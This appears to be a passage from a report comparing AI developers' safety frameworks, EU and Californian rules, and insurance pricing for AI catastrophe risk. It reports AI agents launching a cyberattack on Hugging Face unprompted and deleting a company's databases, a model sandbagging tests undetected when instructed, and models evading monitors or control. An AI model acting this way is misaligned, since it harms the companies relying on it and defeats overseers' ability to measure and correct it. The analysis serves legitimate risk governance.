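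OpenAI used to give some of these hazards more weight. Its first framework, from 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as a single category. The 2025 version kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category but moved long-range autonomy and replication to research, because the threat models for those two were not yet mature enough. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face without human direction, which falls under long-range autonomy.

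There is a reasonable case for the criterion, since a company can't enforce a threshold it can't test, and a long list of untestable dangers might only look responsible. But a company could instead assume that a model has a dangerous ability until tests rule it out. OpenAI already does something like this for sandbagging. If it can't get a model to show its full ability, it will use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

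OpenAI extended its safety policies several times in 2026. In May, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI was still rating models by the April 2025 definitions in September.

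### The same hazards at Google and Meta

Google DeepMind follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which was updated to version 3.1 in April. The framework defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities that would let a model cause severe harm if it had no safeguards. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm. Google therefore uses "tracked" for its lower tier, while OpenAI uses it for its most serious categories.

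The companies sort the same hazards quite differently:

| Hazard | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked Category | Critical and Tracked levels | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked Category | Critical level | Included |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Critical and Tracked levels | Held back for research |
| Mass manipulation | Outside the framework | Exploratory Critical level | Only fraud and scams |
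| AI speeding up AI research | Tracked Category | Critical levels | Part of loss of control |
| AI evading human control | Research Categories | Tracked level | Partly included |

Manipulation illustrates the difference. Google describes research on it as nascent, much as OpenAI describes some of its Research Categories, but still sets a provisional threshold. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, on a scale that adds to severe harm. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a model meets such a vague definition. Still, a provisional threshold seems better than none, because somebody has to decide what would count as alarming and then look for it.

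For misalignment, Google also puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. A model reaches the Tracked level when Google "cannot rule out" that its understanding of its situation and its ability to get around basic oversight would let it significantly undermine human control. Google then reassesses the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model inside the company.

Meta added loss of control to its safety framework in April 2026, defining it as people losing the ability to direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system, with no feasible way to regain it. Meta looks for failures in its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in use. It doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow, many of which it thinks nobody can foresee. Checking these controls is a sensible way to prepare for unprecedented hazards, since an engineer can test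 whether a monitor works without knowing what it will need to catch.

The first tests are fairly simple. Meta, for example, checks whether a model can complete software tasks that take a professional at least two hours, change its behaviour when it recognises that it is being tested, or carry out a second task alongside the assigned one. A model that can do any of these faces harder and more realistic tests. Leading models probably pass the two-hour test already, since METR had reported success on three-hour tasks by the spring of 2026.

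Some of Meta's thresholds are surprisingly lenient. Its illustrative conditions for accepting a model include a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. Meta says it may revise these figures, and it combines them with other evidence.

Meta also has not yet included physical harm from AI-controlled machines, people becoming unable to supervise AI, or models escaping by copying themselves, because methods for testing these are too new. But a model can still reach the highest threshold by introducing a new catastrophic risk whose likelihood or severity Meta can't bound, if the model is essential to the threat and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment.

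### Who decides and what follows

All four companies in this comparison, including Anthropic, judge their own products:

| Company | Who decides | Main evidence | What follows at the highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Automated tests, then expert studies | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google | An unnamed "governance function" | Early warning tests, expert assessment, incident data | Release needs safeguards and a safety case |
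| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Threat scenarios, tests, attempts to break safeguards | Development continues only if the risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Regular reports on abilities, threats and safeguards | Anthropic argues publicly that the risk is acceptable, and delays only in limited circumstances |

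The companies differ most in how easily an outsider could hold their decision-makers to account. Meta names the two posts that make the decision. OpenAI's leaders can reject their advisory group's recommendation, though a board committee oversees their decisions. Google says it has assigned responsibilities at every level but doesn't say who makes the final decision.

Anthropic made the largest change to what happens when a model reaches a threshold. It had promised in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, but dropped that unilateral promise in the February 2026 revision. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The policy covers threats including chemical and biological weapons,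 sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of AI research.

Anthropic argues that a developer who pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead, and that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. Both points are fair, and a written report can also cover a poorly measured hazard that no threshold fits. But the old promise was valuable because it limited what Anthropic could decide under commercial pressure, and a report the company writes about itself limits it much less.

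Meta moved in a similar direction. Under its first framework, the response was "Stop" at the critical threshold and "Do not release" at the high one. The second is less drastic and allows development and deployment with enough safeguards. Meta also made its thresholds easier to reach, so more hazards can trigger a response. A model now needs only to contribute substantially to a threat, whereas before it had to be essential to it.

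Past incidents matter again when companies decide how strong safeguards should be. Google may consider how often related events have happened and accept weaker safeguards if the record suggests misuse is unlikely. This brings back the zero-numerator problem for unprecedented hazards. A new ability has no history of misuse because nobody had it before, so the lack of incidents is a poor reason to accept weaker safeguards.

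Companies may also take rivals' models into account. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. This makes some sense for misuse, since a criminal refused by one model will turn to another, but much less for a fault in the model itself. The risk that a rival's agents will delete data at 10,000 companies doesn't reduce the damage OpenAI's agents could do at 10,000 others. Google seems to recognise the difference, because it lists rival models as a factor when judging safeguards against misuse but not against misalignment.

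### What European and Californian law adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the European market or society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused.

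Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory can't skip manipulation on the grounds that the tests for it are immature. It must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, using sources that include incidents, near misses, expert opinion and research on similar models.

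The Code also reintroduces likelihood. For each systemic risk, developers must write scenarios, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity, either in numbers or on a qualitative scale. They then compare the result with risk tiers they defined in advance, mainly by capability, including at least one the model hasn't reached. Developers still choose their own tiers and decide what is acceptable, but they must show their reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

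The Code has another advantage for unprecedented hazards. It lists features that can make a risk systemic, including how widely people use a model, how fast the harm would spread, whether the harm could set off further failures, and how hard it would be to reverse. A company that looks only at a model's abilities could entirely overlook how widely people use it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test models against them and apply safeguards. Developers must also follow their published framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't set the thresholds itself.

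Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material" and involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets a damage threshold more than 100 times higher. A harm that nobody has imagined is probably not foreseeable, so SB 53 can't require much preparation for it.

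Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California, usually within 15 days. These can include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, even if no disaster follows. Over time, the reports could give the state something like the record of accident precursors that nuclear regulators have built up since 1979.

### Whether developers look for unknown risks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is the most detailed assessment of these documents so far. Researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

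Almost all of the frameworks had the same gaps. Companies rarely stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or which abilities would make them pause development. They also had no systematic way of finding unknown risks. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons won't reveal other risks, however well designed it is. The study therefore gave credit for open-ended red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company explore what a model can do without a particular threat in mind.

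The researchers scored what companies had written, so a company that explores its models thoroughly but doesn't describe the work would score badly. A company could also score well and then ignore its framework. A score of 35% therefore doesn't mean that a company has dealt with 35% of the risk. But the missing procedures are still a weakness, because unwritten work is easy to drop when a release is late.

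The study came before the 2026 revisions. Meta now describes periodic workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes, and says it will design new tests if they find one. It also admits that "unknown unknowns" will remain. Google says it keeps checking whether to add other kinds of risk to its framework. These are improvements, but neither company says how much effort it will put into the search or what would show that the search had failed.

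### A threshold written before the capability existed

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity is the best test so far of whether a company can prepare for an ability that no model has. In the April 2025 version of its framework, first published in December 2023, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models couldn't yet pose severe cybersecurity risks, with or without safeguards. It still defined a Critical level for new kinds of threat "with no ready precedent".

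A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached that level.

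OpenAI's existing tests were already too easy for its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system.

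Before anyone had used Astra in a catastrophic attack, OpenAI concluded that it met the Critical threshold. The definition requires "many" critical systems, but the published evidence describes only a few, so the conclusion was a cautious one that depended partly on OpenAI's judgement of how far the results would generalise.

The consequences were less clear-cut than the framework suggested. OpenAI had said it would halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified good enough safeguards. It had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI paused the work that didn't meet its new security rules but let smaller-scale training continue, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

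OpenAI cited both the rating and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for the slowdown. The attack led directly to a two-week pause in some training, so it is hard to know how much the threshold would have achieved by itself. The threshold did lead OpenAI to monitor all internal use of Astra with tools, and OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running a model.

OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gave no probability. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards, such as software that detects harmful requests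 and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. Whether the remaining risk is small enough depends on how well these safeguards work together, which outsiders can't easily check.

Independent evidence came in December from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

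AISI thinks the result supports the Critical rating of both models. It is particularly relevant to the second part of OpenAI's definition, because the models had to find their own way through a whole network. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. A real company with alert staff would be harder to attack, but probably not by enough to make the result reassuring.

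Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reported that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". A model had first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. OpenAI's written definition of the threshold stayed useful for longer than the tests did. This is a good argument for describing a dangerous ability in words early, even when nobody can yet measure it well, and against requiring a hazard to be measurable before tracking it.

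Astra also exposed a weakness in all capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers told it to. OpenAI had no evidence that the model did this without being told to in its safety tests. But a model that did would appear to be below every threshold, and the company would have no reason to add the safeguards those thresholds trigger.

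### The example hazard under each framework

The example hazard falls just short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is plausible, it would be new at that scale, and its effects would be immediate. It is only partly measurable, because tests can measure how often a model disobeys but not how far the damage would spread through thousands of companies.

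Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity means OpenAI needs safeguards against the model misbehaving as well as against criminals. OpenAI has added monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, which might stop agents that begin to act against instructions. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's databases didn't need to be an expert hacker. A less capable model that reaches no threshold could cause the same kind of damage if enough companies gave it permission to delete their data.

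Google's closest match for the hazard of AI agents doing $100 billion in damage is the Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches that level, Google can consider the scale of deployment and past misbehaviour, both of which matter for this hazard. But agents could do that much damage quickly and openly, and a model with no skill at hiding might never reach the level.

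Meta would have a similar difficulty. It looks for models that disable or evade monitors, but a monitor might record every deletion and still raise the alarm too late. Its definition of loss of control also requires that people can't feasibly regain control. If engineers stopped all the agents by the evening, the event might not count, even if it had caused $100 billion in damage.

When Anthropic assesses sabotage risk, it considers how much people rely on an AI system and what the system can access, which comes closer to covering a fault shared by thousands of customers. A Risk Report could discuss such a fault even if it didn't exactly fit any threshold. Since the February revision, though, that finding wouldn't automatically oblige Anthropic to pause.

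The hazard fits the law better than it fits most company frameworks. Under the EU Code, a developer would have to assess it as a form of loss of control and consider the number of users and the chance of cascading failures. Under SB 53, the damage easily passes the threshold, and agents that ignore their users' instructions could count as evading control. Lawyers might still argue over whether losses at 10,000 companies caused by one fault are a single incident.

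A developer could fill much of the gap by setting a threshold for a model's reach as well as its abilities. For example, once agents running on one model could delete important data at 1,000 companies, the developer would have to show that it could stop all those agents within minutes. The developer could rehearse that shutdown now, without first agreeing on how likely it is to be needed.

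## How insurers treat AI losses that have no claims history

Many insurers spent 2026 arranging to exclude AI risk from their policies, which limits how well insurance prices can show how much weight an AI threat deserves. Those prices might otherwise be a good guide, because insurers lose money when they charge too little. A developer can prepare for a hazard without estimating how likely it is, but an insurer that covers the hazard has to set a price, even if nobody has ever made a claim.

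### How an ordinary premium works

Insurers start by multiplying frequency by severity. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops against fire. Past claims show that one shop in 500 has a fire each year and that the average fire costs $500,000. The insurer should expect 20 fires and $10 million in claims, or $1,000 per shop. It adds a margin for costs, profit and the chance of a bad year, and might charge $1,500.

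The margin can be this small because fires in different shops are mostly unrelated. In about 95% of years there will be between 12 and 29 fires, so the insurer needs little spare money to get through a bad year. It also knows that a fire can't cost much more than the shop and its stock are worth.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense the usual requirements into six conditions. They apply them to several AI losses, including false output ("hallucination") and the failure of one model that many companies use:

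| Condition | False output | One model failing at many companies |
|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Met |
| Insurers can judge probability and severity | Met | Partly met |
| Losses are independent | Met | Fails |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Met | Fails |
| Clients can afford the premium | Met | Fails |
| Clients don't cause the loss on purpose | Met | Met |

Although the first column looks generous, an insurer can at least cap each claim over false AI output and spread the claims over many clients. No insurer in the study has published its losses from AI policies, and Allen's examples of false output range from C$812 for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to a $110 million defamation claim against Google.

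The example hazard, in which many agents built on one model cause $100 billion in damage at once, belongs in the second column. It has no loss history, it would strike thousands of clients on the same day, and the damage might exceed $100 billion. Leung and colleagues think the last condition holds because clients don't control the company that makes the model. This reasoning is less convincing for agents, because clients decide what their agents can delete, and a well-insured client might be less careful about it.

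### Why correlation matters more than the average

Suppose 10,000 companies each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing $10 million because of their AI agents. If the losses are independent, an insurer that covers all of them should expect ten claims a year, or $100 million. It will get more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so $200 million is nearly always enough to cover a year's claims.

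If one shared fault instead causes all the losses, the expected loss is still $100 million a year, or $10,000 per company. But the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and owes $100 billion in the other. It therefore needs access to $100 billion, and the investors who put that money at risk want to be paid for it. If they ask for an extra 5% a year, that adds $5 billion to the insurer's annual costs and raises the premium from about $10,000 per company to $510,000.

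A real insurer would pay less than this, because the same capital can also back hurricane and earthquake policies. The industry can survive a loss of this size if it has planned for one. Hurricane Katrina cost insurers about $65 billion in 2005, or roughly $100 billion in today's money. Even so, few companies would pay close to 50 times their expected loss. Allen cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in which more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit cover of generative AI.

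### The exclusions of 2026

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default, which insurers call "silent" cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the industry's reason is that one AI mistake could lead to thousands of identical claims. For example, a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line could approve a whole run of defective products before anyone noticed.

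*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three forms of AI exclusion. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies, which pay for harm to other people. Another excludes only advertising injury, such as defamation. The third excludes injury and damage from a company's products or finished work.

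Insurers took up the forms quickly. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level filing records by the end of July 2026, up from zero in mid-2025, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Of these, 2,369 were already in force. The count covers filings rather than policies, so it doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

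Allen reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. The groups include Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG, though AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. W.R. Berkley's especially broad wording bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because of a false accusation.

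Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Jergler that exclusions keep cover available, because without them an insurer might refuse a client altogether. That is a fair point about a builder who uses AI for one estimate and still needs insurance against falling scaffolding. But in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if exclusions are too broad. For example, Rosanes shows that if the builder's AI-assisted estimate contributes to a later claim, the broadest form could remove cover for it, even though people did the rest of the job without AI.

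The ISO forms would probably matter little for the example hazard, because standard general liability policies don't treat lost data as property damage. A company whose agents deleted its databases would claim under its cyber policy or its cover for technology errors. Those policies often don't mention agents. Some cover the acts of a "user", and if the policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not pay for what an agent did. ISO's parent company confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for agents.

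The company couldn't recover much from the developer either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spent $200,000 on agents in that period and lost $10 million could recover at most $200,000.

### Specialist policies

A few companies sell the AI cover that other insurers are removing. Armilla offers up to $25 million per client and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million, if the client's AI agents pass an audit with quarterly tests. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees on a target, such as an error rate, and pays if the system misses it. OpenAI has reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million, which is 0.3% of the damage in the example hazard.

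These limits would cover any single victim in the example, since each of the 10,000 companies loses only $10 million. But an insurer that covers 1,000 of them would owe $10 billion on the same day. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 policies, policy additions and exclusions, and found none that publicly covers the accumulated losses when one model's failure hits many clients. They expect insurers to start capping their total payout for any one developer's failure, or to exclude such failures.

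Estimates of how much AI risk insurers cover depend on what people count. Leung and colleagues found that when insurers took a visible position on whether a product covered a threat, they claimed to cover it slightly more than half the time. An earlier table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, marked about 80% of combinations of AI risk and policy type as excluded. But the Geneva table covers only the main types of corporate insurance, while Leung and colleagues included the specialists. They also relied on public materials such as marketing, so their figure is an upper bound.

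Specialist cover doesn't closely follow recorded incidents. A companion study matched the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline of a system's accuracy, although the study found no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift is easy to write into a contract because both sides can measure it. Developers favour measurable hazards in their safety frameworks for a similar reason.

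The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and the two scholars think a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyber risk. They are probably right about everyday mistakes, where claims will accumulate and insurers will learn from them. But insurers would learn little from those claims about a fault that strikes 10,000 clients at once.

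### What a premium reveals about probability

Nearly all of the $510,000 premium in the example pays for the capital, so the premium is a poor guide to how likely the insurer thinks the hazard is. Dividing the premium by the $10 million payout gives a 5.1% chance of the hazard happening each year, but the insurer believes the chance is 0.1%. If the insurer then cut its estimate to 0.01%, the premium would fall only to $501,000.

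Disagreement among experts also raises prices. In the early 1990s, the economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues asked professional underwriters, who decide which risks to insure and at what price, to set premiums for hypothetical risks. The underwriters set considerably higher premiums when the probability was uncertain than when it was well established, even if the best estimate was the same.

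An exclusion is even harder to interpret. Home insurance normally excludes war and nuclear accidents, but that isn't evidence that either is likely. An insurer may exclude AI losses because it expects many claims, because all the claims might come at once, because it can't see how its clients use AI, or because it wants to sell AI cover separately. AIG's filing may show only that the company wanted the option to exclude them.

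Policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI losses are no better evidence of how likely those losses are. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in this "silent" cover, which nobody has priced. Those insurers charge nothing for the hazard, but they haven't concluded that its probability is zero.

Differences between premiums are more informative than the size of any one premium. If an insurer offers the same cover to two similar companies and charges 40% less to the one with offline backups, the insurer probably believes that backups reduce the risk. That gives a regulator some evidence about which precautions work, though neither premium shows how likely a $100 billion disaster is.

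### Pricing other disasters with little history

Insurers have dealt with rare catastrophes before. In 1992 Hurricane Andrew cost them about $15.5 billion and bankrupted several companies that had relied too heavily on a few decades of claims. Most large insurers now use catastrophe models instead. A modeller simulates thousands of years of storms, calculates the wind at each insured address, estimates the damage to each building and applies the terms of each policy. The insurer uses the results to estimate its average annual loss and how often losses will exceed a given amount.

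This works for hurricanes because physics and weather records limit which storms the computer can simulate. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum take a first step towards an AI version for CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers. They sort AI disasters into six families, including bad decisions by AI systems that act on their own and failures of technology that many companies share. The example hazard combines these two families.

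Modellers also need to know who would be affected and how often each event happens, and both are hard to find out for AI. Laux and colleagues point out that an insurer can scan a company from outside and see that it uses a certain AI model, but cannot easily see what the company uses it for. Frequency is a deeper problem because the simulation only returns the frequency the modeller entered. If she puts the example hazard into ten of 10,000 simulated years, the result will be an annual chance of one in 1,000.

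Lloyd's of London, a market where many separate syndicates sell insurance, has a method that works without knowing how often a disaster happens. It gives its syndicates a set of disasters, such as a hurricane in Florida or a bomb in Manhattan, and has them calculate what each would cost, mainly to find out whether the syndicates could pay. Lloyd's has also published scenarios of events that have never happened. In 2015 it worked with Cambridge researchers on one in which a cyberattack blacks out the northeastern United States. They estimated that the attack would cost the economy $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the worst version, and would cost insurers $21 billion to $71 billion.

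Insurers would therefore have paid less than a tenth of the damage in that scenario. If the same were true of the example hazard, an insurer might sensibly plan for an industry loss of $10 billion, while a government would have to consider the full $100 billion.

Another method is to imagine a worse version of a real event. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 cost America's largest companies an estimated $5.4 billion, but engineers could repair the machines because the faulty update hadn't destroyed any data. Suppose, for illustration, that such an outage happens once in ten years, that one in 20 destroys data, and that one in five of those costs $100 billion. The chance of a disaster that size is then one in 1,000 a year. Nuclear regulators analyse precursors in a similar way. This example covers ordinary software faults, but an insurer would need different numbers for agents that resist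 being stopped.

### Cyber insurance before and after NotPetya

Insurers can face large, disputed claims when they don't price a hazard that their policies cover, as happened with cyberattacks. The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, but many property policies didn't mention cyberattacks. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay because they regarded the attack as an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, the day before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

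Insurers had promised to pay for cyber losses while giving them almost no weight in their prices. Lloyd's later told its syndicates to state in each policy whether it covered these losses, starting with some types of insurance in January 2020. Some policies then excluded cyber losses, but clients could now see the gaps and buy separate cover.

AI insurers may go through the same sequence faster, since they have introduced exclusions before a disaster. This puts them in a better position than insurers were in 2017, but exclusions shift losses to others without reducing them. The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that cyber insurance did much to improve security, because insurers competed on price and rarely enforced strict requirements.

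### When a government takes the largest losses

A government can cover the worst case if private insurers won't. In 1957, when private companies would insure a nuclear plant for no more than $60 million, the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of public cover. A government study that year estimated that a severe accident could cause up to $7 billion in damage. Experts' guesses at the likelihood of such an accident ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor each year. Congress didn't need to settle that dispute to decide who would pay.

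Today each US nuclear plant carries $500 million of private insurance, and after a larger accident all reactor owners contribute to a pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The owners' liability ends there, and Congress would decide how to handle any remaining damage. Britain created a similar pool for terrorism in 1993 after bombings in London, and the United States set up a terrorism insurance programme in 2002.

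The report by AIUC and its partners proposes a version for AI, with about $500 million of private cover below an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The example hazard would empty a $30 billion pool and leave $70 billion unpaid. Allen supports preparing such a scheme but points out that AI is harder to define than nuclear power, because reactors are at known sites while a model may run inside millions of business processes. He also wants the law to define in advance which disasters would trigger the scheme, to avoid another dispute like Merck's.

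Leung and colleagues think a public scheme is the least likely arrangement to form soon, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. They also consider catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Nobody has agreed on what event should trigger such a bond for AI. An outage at a developer is easy to verify, but the example hazard could happen while every server was working.

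A government backstop also makes premiums less informative about risk. Once the government covers the largest losses, insurers have no reason to charge for them, and companies have less reason to prevent them. A low premium might then reflect the backstop rather than low risk.

### The terrorism data call

The American terrorism programme collects data from insurers through a "data call", which includes a hypothetical radiological attack on Atlanta. The instructions specify 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of caesium-137 and a plume that drifts about ten kilometres to the northeast. Insurers have to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and medical treatment for workers inside the zone. As Carpenter and colleagues point out, insurers report mainly total losses and don't have to estimate how likely the attack is.

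The scenario specifies a street corner and a wind direction, even though nobody expects the event to happen exactly that way, because an insurer has to look up which of its clients are inside the plume. Two insurers with the same total business could have very different losses if one covers several downtown office towers.

A regulator could do the same for agents. It could ask every insurer what it would owe if, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, all agents running on a named model began deleting every file they had permission to delete, and engineers needed three hours to stop them. Many insurers would have to answer that they don't know which clients use the model. Finding that out would be useful, and it wouldn't require anyone to agree on a probability first.

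### Writing scenarios and pricing them separately

Carpenter and colleagues want to run this kind of exercise continuously and add the missing probabilities. One group, which could belong to a government agency, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed scenario. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The first group combines these estimates with ones based on real events, publishes the scenario and the result, and starts the next scenario.

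Detailed scenarios help people find precautions as well as set prices. In one scenario, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then use. Spelling out these steps makes it easier to see where someone could stop the plot. For instance, the developer could notice the request, or the police could check laboratories for missing chemicals.

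The mathematical part of their proposal measures what an analyst misses if she doesn't do this work. She sees every observed event but picks up imagined ones only by accident. Compared with the scenario-based estimate, her error is:

β = (π − 1)λξ

Here λ is the estimated number of imagined disasters per year, ξ is their average cost, and π is the probability that she takes them into account anyway. The resulting error in her estimate of the annual loss is β. When π is below 1, β is negative, which means her estimate is too low.

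Suppose an AI disaster would cause $100 billion in losses and is expected once every 50 years. The scenario-based estimate is then $2 billion a year. An analyst who gives that estimate a weight of 0.25 counts $500 million a year, a shortfall of $1.5 billion. If the disaster were expected once every 1,000 years, the shortfall would be $75 million.

She also underestimates how much losses can vary from year to year, which determines how much capital an insurer needs. If every disaster costs exactly $100 billion, the standard deviation of annual losses is about $14 billion with the full λ, but only about $7 billion with the quarter of λ that she uses.

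Carpenter and colleagues add the errors together across different kinds of disaster, but when underwriters price several scenarios of the same kind, the model averages their answers. The result therefore depends heavily on how the scenarios are sorted. Two scenarios that each have an expected loss of $2 billion a year add up to $4 billion if they count as different risks, but average $2 billion if they count as the same one. A mass deletion by agents and a mass shutdown by agents could plausibly be classified as the same risk or as different ones.

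Underwriters should price the whole class of similar attacks that the scenario represents. The chance that terrorists bomb that particular corner in Atlanta on that particular morning is practically zero, so pricing only that event would make λ far too low.

### Whether scenario estimates are right on average

The formula compares the analyst's estimate with the underwriters' rather than with the truth, so if the underwriters are badly wrong, part of her supposed error is theirs. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes about the size of losses but assume that these average out to zero. Their main formulas include no comparable error in λ, the number that people disagree about most.

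Suppose the true expected loss is $200 million a year, a tenth of the scenario-based estimate. The underwriters' estimate is then $1.8 billion too high, while the analyst's $500 million estimate is only $300 million too high. In this case, mostly ignoring the scenarios gives a more accurate estimate.

With π at 0.25, the scenario-based estimate is closer to the truth than the analyst's if it is too low, or too high by a factor of less than 1.6. If it is higher than that, the analyst's is closer. Forecasters of AI risk often disagree by a factor of 100, so nobody can be confident of staying within a factor of 1.6. Whether scenario work reduces error therefore depends on how good the underwriters are. Even a less accurate estimate may be worth using, because leaving out a real $100 billion disaster may do more harm than planning for an imaginary one.

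Averaging underwriters' estimates may not cancel their errors, even if the errors are evenly balanced. Suppose the true rate is one in 1,000 a year, and half the underwriters say one in 100 while the other half say one in 10,000. Each half is wrong by a factor of ten, in opposite directions, but the average is about one in 200, five times too high. Averaging also doesn't help with errors that most underwriters share.

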